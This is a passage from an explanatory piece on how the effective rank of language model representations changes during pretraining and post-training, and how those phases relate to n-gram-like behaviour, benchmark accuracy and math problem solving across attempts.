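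Different abilities developed in different phases. As effective rank rose, Pythia models' next-token probabilities became more like those of a program that counts which tokens follow each short phrase in the training data, and this resemblance peaked near the end of the rise. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mostly during the later fall, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases. Li, Agrawal and colleagues describe these links between phases and abilities as mainly correlational. They reproduced the three phases in a small linear model, but only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes, both of which are true of language models.

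The weak directions in an uneven spectrum can still be useful. Keeping only the ten strongest directions reduced SciQ accuracy from 83.8% to 22.5% in Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% in OLMo-2 7B, while removing the strongest directions had little effect. This is evidence against Zang and colleagues' view that the weak directions are mostly noise.

Training after pretraining can also raise or lower effective rank. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, effective rank rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After the reinforcement learning, the model was more likely than before to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts, but less likely to solve one at least once in 256 attempts.
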